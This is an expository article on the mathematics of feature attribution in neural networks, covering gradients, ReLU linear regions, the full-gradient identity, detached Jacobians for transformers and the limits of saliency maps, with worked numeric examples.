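# The mathematics of feature attribution and its relation to what neural networks compute

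## What an attribution is, and the mathematics it uses

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a model and one input, an attribution method assigns each part of the input a number representing its share in the output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the numbers form a heat map over the image. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its input text. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that an output can also be divided among the model's training examples or among internal components such as neurons.

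Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mention uses of attributions such as debugging a network and showing a doctor which part of a scan led the network to its diagnosis. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the features. They trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see. It therefore helps to establish what quantity each number in an attribution is supposed to be, which requires some notation.

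### The network and the score

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping that takes an input x with d features and a function f, and returns d real numbers. Even a mapping that returns zeros for every input satisfies this definition, so any meaning the numbers have must come from further conditions.

The function f is in this case a neural network, which is a composition of layers: the output of each layer is the input of the next. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every result. A network with two such layers and a final weighted sum has the form

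f(x) = W3 σ(W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

where the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are lists of biases. One weighted sum, together with its bias and its σ, is a unit, or neuron.

The simplest common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has a kink at zero, and a unit is "on" when its z is positive and "off" otherwise. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that a composition of affine functions is again affine. Without σ, the expression W2(W1 x + b1) + b2 would therefore reduce to (W2 W1)x + (W2 b1 + b2), a single layer. The kink in ReLU makes the network piecewise affine instead, and near almost every input the network equals a single affine map.

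According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely displaced the ReLU in current language models, and models such as Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use a variant called SwiGLU. SwiGLU multiplies one weighted sum by a smoothly gated version of another. This product is not piecewise affine, so exact results about ReLU networks carry over to these models only in part. The ReLU is still the best place to start because its algebra can be done by hand.

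A classifier has one output per class, and a language model has one per possible next token. An attribution explains a single number, the score, which is usually the output for one class or token before the softmax. The softmax is the final step, which turns outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images to maximise a class's output in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they used the output before the softmax, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. The probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the others.

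The pre-softmax score also has a weakness, because two networks with identical probabilities on every input can have very different attributions for the same class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) observes that adding the same function g(x) to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score. Explaining the difference between two classes' scores avoids this problem because g cancels.

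### Features and baselines

A feature is one entry x_i of the input, such as one measurement in a table or one pixel of a grey-scale image. A token, however, enters the network as a vector with many entries, so practitioners usually add up the entries' attributions to get one number per token.

Measuring how much a feature matters often requires comparing the input with a situation in which the feature is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people do this implicitly when they blame something on a cause, by imagining the cause absent. A network needs a value in every input position, so a feature's value must be replaced rather than left out. The baseline x′ is the reference input that supplies the replacement values. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of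 the data, random samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral in every setting. For instance, black pixels may themselves be evidence.

### The gradient and the chain rule

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which f changes when x_i changes and all other features stay fixed. It is the limit of the ratio (change in f)/(change in x_i) as the change in x_i shrinks to zero. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of all d partial derivatives at the point x. For a small step δ away from x it gives the approximation

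f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x_1)·δ_1 + … + (∂f/∂x_d)·δ_d.

By the chain rule, if x affects f only through an intermediate quantity, the derivative of f with respect to x is the product of the derivatives of the two steps. A unit that computes σ(z), with z = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b, has derivative w_i·σ′(z) with respect to x_i, where σ′ is the slope of σ. When a feature affects the score through several paths, the products for those paths add up. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative as a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so a path contributes only if every unit on it is on.

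For example, let f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At the input (2, 1), both units are on. The path from x1 through the first unit contributes 3·1 = 3 and the path through the second contributes (−1)·1 = −1, so ∂f/∂x1 = 2. For x2, the two paths contribute 3·1 = 3 and (−1)·(−1) = 1, so ∂f/∂x2 = 4. At the input (1, 2), the second unit is off, so its paths contribute 0 and both derivatives equal 3.

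The number of paths grows very quickly with depth, so nobody lists them in practice. Backpropagation computes the same sums by working backwards from the score. It starts with 1 at the output. At each layer it multiplies by the slopes of that layer's units, then by the transposed weight matrix, and passes the result to the layer below. One forward pass determines which units are on, and one backward pass then gives all d partial derivatives. Training uses the same procedure to differentiate a loss with respect to the weights, whereas attribution holds the weights fixed and differentiates the score with respect to the input. The ReLU has no derivative at exactly z = 0, and the usual convention, which Simonyan and colleagues follow, is to use 0 there.

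### The linear model as the solved case

A linear model has the form f(x) = w·x + b = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b. (Strictly, it is affine, but most authors call it linear.) For this model, three different questions about a feature have exact answers.

How fast does the score change with the feature? This is its sensitivity, the partial derivative, and it equals w_i for every input.

How much of the score does the feature supply? This is its contribution, and it requires a baseline. Subtracting the score at the baseline from the score at the input gives

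f(x) − f(x′) = w_1·(x_1 − x′_1) + … + w_d·(x_d − x′_d).

The bias b has cancelled, and each remaining term involves one feature only, so the contribution of feature i is w_i·(x_i − x′_i).

A feature's removal effect is the drop in the score when x′_i replaces x_i and the other features stay the same. The other terms don't change, so the drop is again w_i·(x_i − x′_i). Removing several features at once lowers the score by exactly the sum of their separate removal effects.

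With a zero baseline, contribution and removal effect are both w_i·x_i, while sensitivity is w_i. So a feature with a large weight and a value of zero has high sensitivity but zero contribution.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that w_i·(x_i − x′_i) is the only attribution for a linear model under three conditions: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a feature that the function ignores receives zero, and the attribution of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The term w_i·x_i depends only on feature i, so every other feature gets zero for it and feature i must get the entire change in that term. Adding the attributions for all the terms gives the formula, and the constant b adds nothing because it depends on no feature.

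An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that, even for a linear model, two correct attributions can rank the features in opposite orders. The model predicts a person's total capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment, because the model's sensitivity to it is 10, compared with 1.05 for the first. But most of the predicted capital comes from the first investment, which contributes $105,000 of the $115,000.

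*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanation methods in geoscience, points out that sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output. If the person records only the first investment in thousands of dollars, its value becomes 100 and its weight 1,050. Its contribution is still $105,000, but its sensitivity now looks a hundred times larger than that of the second investment. Comparing sensitivities across features makes sense only when a unit step in one feature is comparable to a unit step in another.

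The literature is inconsistent about whether a feature's attribution in a linear model is its weight or the product of its weight and its value. Simonyan and colleagues say that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear classifier defines the pixel's importance, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues describe practitioners who inspect the products of weights and feature values. Papers also use "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call w_i a local attribution and w_i·x_i a global one, because the weight describes the effect of tiny changes around the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the weight global because it is the same for all inputs, and the product local because it is specific to one input.

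When a function is curved, its sensitivity to an input can differ completely from that input's contribution. The geoscience study takes F(x1, x2) = sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where F = 1. The partial derivatives are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, yet the study credits the whole output to x2, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. Unlike the derivatives, this credit depends on how the formula is written. The same function can be written as (sin(x1) + 1) + (cos(x2) − 1), where the x1 term equals 1 and the x2 term equals 0, so x1 gets all the credit. Only choosing a baseline removes this ambiguity. From the baseline (0, π/2), where F = 0, only x2 changes to reach (0, 0), so x2 accounts for the rise to 1. From (−π/2, 0), where F is also 0, only x1 changes, so x1 accounts for the rise.

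### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to a function when its numbers are correct values of some stated quantity of that function, such as the removal effects above. It is plausible when people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets a stronger requirement for faithfulness, that an explanation accurately represent the reasoning process behind a prediction, and treats this as a matter of degree. The paper also shows that an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Its example is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because the explanation looks sensible exactly when the model is right, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and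 Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, and they add that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. For a linear model, one can check the numbers directly. For large networks, researchers still rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Even when a number is correct, it is a further problem to determine what one can infer from it about the network.

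### The example unit

The smallest network in which the three questions come apart has one ReLU and two features:

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1).

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Setting each feature to either its input value or its baseline value gives the four corners of the unit square.

| x1 | x2 | 2·x1 + x2 − 1 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
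| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Along the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0), only x1 changes. The unit stays at 0 until x1 reaches 1/2, then rises with slope 2. At the end of the edge the sensitivity to x1 is therefore 2, but the score has risen by only 1 because it was flat for the first half of the step. In a linear model, a slope of 2 would have raised the score by 2 over the same step.

At (1, 1), the loss from removing each feature also can't be its contribution if contributions must add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, from 2 to 0, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 1, from 2 to 1. These losses add up to 3, but removing both features lowers the score by only 2, to its baseline value of 0.

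This happens because of the bias of −1 and the kink. The unit produces no output until 2·x1 + x2 exceeds 1, so each feature's contribution depends on whether the other is present. x1 adds 1 to the score without x2 and 2 with it, while x2 adds 0 without x1 and 1 with it. In the linear model, each feature's contribution was the same whatever the other features were. For h, dividing the 2 between x1 and x2 requires a further rule that is not part of the function.

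## The linear map a network applies to one input

The example unit h(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) consists of two affine functions joined along a line. Where 2·x1 + x2 is below 1, the unit is off and h is 0. Where it is above 1, the unit is on and h is 2·x1 + x2 − 1. The unit is nonlinear only because it switches between the two. ReLU networks of any size have the same structure. The input determines which units are on, and with those fixed, the whole network is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with coefficients that can be calculated exactly from the network's weights.

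### From activation pattern to affine map

The activation pattern of an input is the set of ReLU units that are on for that input. For hidden layer l, let z_l be the vector of weighted sums entering the layer's ReLUs, and let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying z_l by D_l keeps the values of the units that are on and sets the others to zero, as the ReLU does, so σ(z_l) = D_l z_l for this input.

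In a network with two hidden layers, substituting D_l for σ gives, step by step,

z_1 = W1 x + b1,

z_2 = W2 D1 z_1 + b2 = W2 D1 W1 x + W2 D1 b1 + b2,

f(x) = W3 D2 z_2 + b3 = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 x + W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

The first term is a matrix times x, and the other terms do not contain x except through D1 and D2. So f(x) = J(x)x + c(x), with

J(x) = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 and c(x) = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

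Each further layer multiplies the expression by a diagonal matrix and a weight matrix, then adds a bias. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the general formula by induction on the number of layers.

J and c depend on x only through the activation pattern, so they are the same for all inputs with the same pattern, which form a linear region. Wei and colleagues also show that this region is convex and has flat sides. A first-layer unit is on where a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, which is a linear inequality. With the first layer's pattern fixed, z_2 is an affine function of x, so the conditions on the second layer are also linear inequalities, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Inside a region, a small enough step leaves the pattern unchanged, so J(x) is also the matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. For a single score, it is one row,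 the gradient ∇f(x).

The function 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) from the previous section has a first weight matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a second with the single row (3, −1). At (2, 1) both units are on, so J = 3·(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 4). At (1, 2) the second unit is off, which removes its row, so J = 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3). Both results match the derivatives from the chain rule.

Multiplying out the matrix product gives the path sum from the chain rule. J_ki, the entry of J for feature i and output k, is the sum over all paths from i to k of the product of the weights and 0/1 factors along each path. The constant c_k is the same sum over the paths that start at a bias instead of a feature. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) uses the path form because it also covers networks with skip connections and parallel branches, which are not a single chain of matrices.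 Max-pooling passes on the largest value in each group, so on a given input it also acts as a matrix, with 0/1 entries that select one value per group. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed affine map that one can fold into the neighbouring weights and biases.

### How many regions there are

A layer of 64 units has 2^64 on/off patterns, about 1.8 × 10^19, but most of them never occur. Each unit in the first layer switches along a flat boundary, and m such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

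C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. For 64 units and five inputs this comes to 8,303,633. Wei and colleagues trained a network of that size and counted its regions exactly, within a box where every feature lies between −1 and 1. They found 2,149,855. A network with four layers of 32 units and only four inputs had 2,294,901.

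*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) restates a lower bound by Guido Montúfar under which the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer can split every region made by the previous layers. But *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) derives exponential growth only when each layer splits every existing region into at least k pieces, for some fixed k > 1. Without this condition, the count is only guaranteed not to fall as layers are added.

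Actual networks can have far fewer regions than the maximum. In one comparison by Wei and colleagues, with three inputs and 32 units per layer, adding a fourth layer raised the count only from 96,551 to 102,922. In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) study networks with a single input and random initial weights. They prove that, in the limit of very wide layers, the expected number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

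Enumerating an image classifier's linear regions over its whole input space is infeasible, but they can be counted on a plane. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions on planes through three images from different classes. A small classifier of handwritten digits had 12,817 regions, and a somewhat larger classifier of clothing images had 78,178. The counts depended strongly on the training method. With the same architectures, SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, produced 4,297 and 8,080 regions, at somewhat lower accuracy.

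These counts measure how finely a network divides its inputs, but not how much J changes from one region to the next. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions had nearly the same affine function as nearby regions. However small the region is, f(x) = J(x)x + c(x) is exact at x. The region's size only limits how far from x the same J and c remain valid.

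### Networks without biases

If all biases are zero, every term of c(x) is zero, so f(x) = J(x)x. For a single score, this is ∇f(x)·x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) derive this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* from how such networks respond to scaling of the input.

For any k > 0, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), because multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of z. A weighted sum without a bias also scales with its inputs. If the input is kx instead of x, every layer therefore passes on the factor k, and

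f(kx) = k·f(x).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to k. By the chain rule, the left side becomes ∇f(kx)·x, and the right side becomes f(x). Setting k = 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x = (∂f/∂x_1)·x_1 + … + (∂f/∂x_d)·x_d.

The terms on the right are the gradient × input attributions, each of which is a feature's partial derivative multiplied by the feature's value. In the example without biases, at (2, 1), they are 2·2 = 4 and 4·1 = 4, which sum to the score, 3·ReLU(3) − ReLU(1) = 8. A bias-free network also has f(0) = 0, so for such networks gradient × input satisfies completeness with a baseline of zero, meaning that the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

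### The full-gradient identity

Biases break the scaling rule. The example unit equals 2 at (1, 1), but at (2, 2) it equals 5 and not 4. Srinivas and Fleuret restore the rule by scaling the biases along with the input, as if each bias were an additional feature. If F(x, b) is the score as a function of the features and all the biases, then F(kx, kb) = k·F(x, b). Differentiating with respect to k and setting k = 1 as before gives the full-gradient identity:

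f(x) = ∇_x f(x)·x + ∇_b f(x)·b.

The second term multiplies each bias in the network by the score's partial derivative with respect to that bias and sums the products. It is the constant c(x) from the matrix derivation.

The example unit is on at (1, 1), so J = (2, 1). The derivative with respect to the bias is 1 and the bias is −1, so c = −1. The identity gives 2·1 + 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 2, the correct score.

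Subtracting the score at the baseline cancels the bias in a linear model, but not here, because c differs between the two points. At the baseline (0, 0), the unit is off and all its derivatives are 0, so c is 0, whereas at (1, 1) c is −1. Gradient × input assigns 2 and 1 to the two features, a total of 3, but the score rises by only 2. The remaining −1 comes from the threshold, and the identity does not divide it between the features.

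Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to leave such amounts with the biases because this avoids choosing a baseline. Their example is f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0, so the identity assigns the entire score of 1 to the bias a and nothing to x. This correctly describes the affine function at x = 2, but it is an unsatisfactory explanation of why the score is 1 there and 0 at x = 0, since only x differs between the two cases.

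The bias terms can also be large. Srinivas and Fleuret count the stored averages that batch normalisation subtracts as biases too, and they report that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit biases. To draw a heat map for an image network, they take the absolute values of the bias terms in each layer, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them to a similar map of gradient × input. The resulting map, FullGrad, shows where the terms are large, but its values no longer sum to the score.

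For a smooth activation function σ, the derivative alone leaves out part of each unit's output, even without biases. Srinivas and Fleuret write σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + r and treat the remainder r as an additional bias. Armenta instead replaces the slope σ′(z) with the ratio σ(z)/z, which leaves no remainder when multiplied by z. At z = 0.105, tanh has a slope of 0.9891 and a ratio of 0.9963. Both decompositions are exact, but their coefficients differ, and in a deep network these differences compound along every path. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are the same except at the kink.

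### What the map determines, and what it leaves out

Armenta's paper, from September 2026, examines how much J and c reveal about a network. For a classifier, it arranges them in a matrix with one row per class, one column per feature and one last column for the biases:

M(x) = [J(x) diag(x) | c(x)].

Each row of the matrix contains the gradient × input attributions for one class, followed by that class's bias term, and sums to the class's score. For the usual 1,000-class image networks, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns.

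Armenta proves that for ReLU networks M(x) depends only on the function the network computes near x. Inside a linear region, J is the derivative of the function and c equals f(x) − J(x)x, and neither depends on how the weights produce the function. Two networks that compute the same function near x therefore have the same matrix at x, even if their depths and widths differ. This is a local form of implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

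The result requires that x not lie on a boundary between regions. Armenta's counterexample is g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere. At x = 1 both ReLUs receive an input of 0, where the usual convention sets their slope to 0, so the matrix is [0 | 1], whereas a network that computes x directly has the matrix [1 | 0].

Conversely, M(x) determines the local function whenever no feature of x is zero. Dividing each feature's column by the feature's value gives J, and the last column is c. For the example unit at (1, 1), M = [2, 1 | −1], so the local function is 2·x1 + x2 − 1. At (1, 0), M = [2, 0 | −1], and the weight of x2 cannot be recovered because it has been multiplied by zero.

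Hidden activations, the outputs of a network's internal units, have neither property. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes the unit's activation but not the network's function. It is also possible to change the function near x without changing any activation at x. The example unit illustrates both:

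| Network | Activation at (1, 1) | Score at (1, 1) | M at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1) | 2 | 2 | [2, 1 \| −1] |
| 0.1·ReLU(20·x1 + 10·x2 − 10) | 20 | 2 | [2, 1 \| −1] |
| ReLU(3·x1 + 2·x2 − 3) | 2 | 2 | [3, 2 \| −3] |

The second network computes the same function as the first, with an activation ten times as large. The third has the same activation and score as the first at (1, 1), but its score changes faster when either feature changes on its own. Activations alone therefore do not show how the score depends on the input.

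One limit of M(x) is that it does not show where the region ends. Armenta compares ReLU(x − 1) with ReLU(x). Both have the matrix [0 | 0] for every x between −1 and 0, yet at x = 0.75 the first function is 0 and the second is 0.75.

M(x) also depends on where the input scale places zero. Suppose we add 1 to both features of the example unit and adjust the bias to keep the scores the same. The unit becomes ReLU(2·u1 + u2 − 4) and the input becomes (2, 2). The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient × input is now (4, 2) and the bias term is −4. The invariance therefore holds when different weights encode the same function, but not when the input is encoded differently.

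Adding up the paths also discards how much each one contributes. In one of Armenta's examples, two networks each have one input and two hidden units. For positive x, the hidden units of the first network add x and 2x to the output, while those of the second add 1.5x each. Both networks compute 3x and have the same matrix M(x), so M(x) does not determine how much each hidden unit contributes.

Similar outputs also do not guarantee similar matrices. Armenta proves that for any nonzero input x, there are two networks of the same architecture whose outputs are arbitrarily close at every input but whose matrices at x are arbitrarily far apart. Adding small, steep ripples to a function barely changes its values but can greatly change its derivative. Two models that give nearly the same outputs on every test can therefore have quite different attributions.

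The matrix can also change abruptly within one network. At (0.25, 0.5), on the boundary of the example unit, the score is 0. M is [0, 0 | 0] just on the "off" side and close to [0.5, 0.5 | −1] just on the "on" side. The entries sum to about 0 on both sides, so the score is continuous although the attributions jump. Armenta measured such changes with six adversarial attacks, which make small alterations to an image to change its classification. On three large image networks, the matrix typically moved at least twice as far as the scores.

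Armenta reports negative results for the matrix on two practical tasks. Earlier work had proposed using it to detect adversarial images. In a comparison on AlexNet, an image classifier, the activations of the network's second-to-last layer did better with five of six detectors and against all 16 attacks. Armenta also tried to use the matrix to construct counterfactuals, altered inputs meant to receive a different classification, but all 54 attempts failed. The paper does not claim that the matrix gives better attributions than other methods. Its theorems establish that gradient × input with a bias column faithfully records the local function, but they do not establish that it is a useful explanation.

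### Transformers and the detached Jacobian

The derivation above does not carry over directly to language models, which are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and repeatedly updates these vectors. Attention layers mix information between tokens using weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its size. Attention, normalisation and gated units such as SwiGLU are not piecewise affine.

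Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, observes that each of them nevertheless has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. For a particular input x*, one can run the model, record every A(x*), and then hold these matrices constant:

- In normalisation, x/s(x) becomes x/s(x*), where s is the measure of size.
- In attention, the weights stay at their values for x*, and only the vectors that they average, which are linear in x, continue to vary.
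- In a SwiGLU unit, Swish(Wx)·(Zx) becomes Swish(Wx*)·(Zx), where Swish(z) is z times a smooth factor between 0 and 1.

All remaining operations are linear, and many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers. Differentiating the modified computation gives what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix J_i for each token i. The model's output embedding, the vector from which it computes the scores of possible next tokens, is then

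y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_k x_k.

Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2; the largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction matched the output embedding with a relative error of about 10^-6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-3 in 16-bit arithmetic. A later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), reports errors below 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the precision rises, so it is evidently rounding error. This is expected because each frozen matrix times its input gives the original result by construction.

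The scaling argument helps explain why the ordinary Jacobian fails this test. If f(kx) = k^n·f(x), differentiating as before gives ∇f(x)·x = n·f(x). A product of two linear functions has n = 2, so gradient × input adds up to twice the product's value. Normalisation has n = 0, because doubling a vector does not change the normalised result, so gradient × input adds up to zero. Freezing one factor of the product, or the divisor in the normalisation, makes n equal to 1.

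The exact reconstruction is a much weaker result than the corresponding one for ReLU networks. In a ReLU network, exactly one J and one c satisfy f(x) = Jx + c throughout a region. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at x*. Golden writes that a short distance away it "will be extremely different", and the later version of the paper describes the model as pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear. Golden considers this less serious for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, not arbitrary nearby points. But replacing one token with another also moves the input to a different point, where the old matrices no longer apply.

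Matching the network's output at a single input also doesn't determine the matrices. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the score at (3, 2) is 6. Freezing x1 at 3 leaves 3·x2, which assigns all 6 to x2, while freezing x2 at 2 leaves 2·x1, which assigns all 6 to x1. Averaging the two assigns 3 to each feature. All three reproduce the score exactly, so exactness can't be used to choose between them.

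The same choice arises in every SwiGLU unit. Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. One could instead freeze Zx, along with the smooth factor inside Swish, and let Wx vary. The output would be the same, but the credit would go to the features W reads instead of those Z reads. In attention, freezing the weights gives a token credit for the information the model copies from it, but none for its influence on where the model attends. If a word matters mainly because it directs attention to another word, the detached Jacobian will give most of the credit to the other word.

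For a nonzero input vector x and output vector y, the matrix y xᵀ/(x·x) maps x exactly to y, since (xᵀx)/(x·x) = 1. One can write this matrix down from x and y alone, without knowing anything else about the network. The detached Jacobian contains far more information, because it comes from the model's weights and intermediate values, but one cannot tell this from its reconstruction error.

Golden offers other evidence that the matrices are meaningful. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. For the sentence about the bridge, the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to plausible next words such as "most", and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's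 processing of unrelated text. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. These results suggest the matrices capture some of what the model does with the phrase. But they come from a few examples, and they would support Golden's choice of frozen factors over the alternatives only if the alternatives did worse on the same tests.

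## The gradient as a measure of local sensitivity

Around a given input, a ReLU network equals the affine map J(x)x + c(x). A saliency map uses only J(x), which for a single score is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues set the map's value at each pixel of a grey-scale image to |∂f/∂x_i|. For a colour image, they take the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's colour channels.

Each value describes only the effect of small changes to one feature. Changing feature i by t changes the score by about t·∂f/∂x_i, with an error that shrinks faster than t. A pixel with twice the derivative therefore needs half the change to move the score by the same small amount. The map shows absolute values, so it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

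As with the linear model, high sensitivity to a pixel does not mean that the pixel contributes to the score. People often read more than sensitivity into the map. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Simonyan and colleagues expected sensitive pixels to coincide with the object in the image, and tested this in a 2013 object-localisation contest. They used saliency maps to start a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, not object locations. The gradients evidently carried information about where objects were, but the test did not measure how much each pixel contributed to the score.

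### How far the approximation holds

For a smooth network, the second derivative limits the error. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let M be the largest absolute value of ∂²f/∂x_i² between x and x + t·e_i. Then

|f(x + t·e_i) − f(x) − t·∂f/∂x_i| ≤ ½·M·t².

After a step of length s, the slope differs from its starting value by at most M·s. Integrating this limit from 0 to t gives a bound of ½·M·t², so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. The same bound holds when several features change together, with t as the length of the step and M as the largest second derivative in its direction.

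The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is smooth and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is at most β/4. If softplus replaces the ReLU in the example unit, the second derivative with respect to x1 is at most 2²·β/4 = β, so the error for a change of t in x1 is at most ½·β·t². This bound grows without limit as β increases, so it does not limit the error for the ReLU itself.

In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts the score exactly within a linear region, because the second derivative is zero there. It gives no information about the score beyond the region's boundary, where some unit switches on or off. Within the region, the weighted sum z_j entering each unit is an affine function of x, so the distance from x to the nearest boundary is the smallest value of |z_j(x)|/‖∇z_j(x)‖ over all units whose z_j varies with x.

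At (1, 1), the example unit has gradient (2, 1) and weighted sum 2, so the boundary where it switches off is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 away. Lowering x1 alone reaches this boundary at x1 = 0, and lowering x2 alone reaches it at x2 = −1. The gradient therefore correctly predicts the effects of removing each feature separately, 2 and 1. For removing both features, it predicts their sum, 3, which is too large because the unit switches off two-thirds of the way to the baseline.

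The gradient is also (2, 1) at every other point in the region, including (0.51, 0), where the score is 0.02, and (10, 10), where the score is 29. It therefore does not reflect the size of the score, how much each feature contributes to it, or the position of the threshold, which depends on the bias.

On the boundary, the function has a kink, so it has no single gradient. At (0.5, 0), raising x1 increases the example unit's score at a rate of 2, while lowering x1 leaves the score unchanged. Backpropagation with the usual convention returns (0, 0), which is correct only for decreases. The softplus version returns (1, 0.5), halfway between the gradients on the two sides.

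An input rarely lies exactly on a boundary but may lie very close to one. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) illustrates how small the regions are in normally trained networks with one hidden layer, and proposes a training penalty that pushes the boundaries away from the training points. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) presents a method for finding a region around an input where the linear approximation is provably stable, and for enlarging such regions during training.

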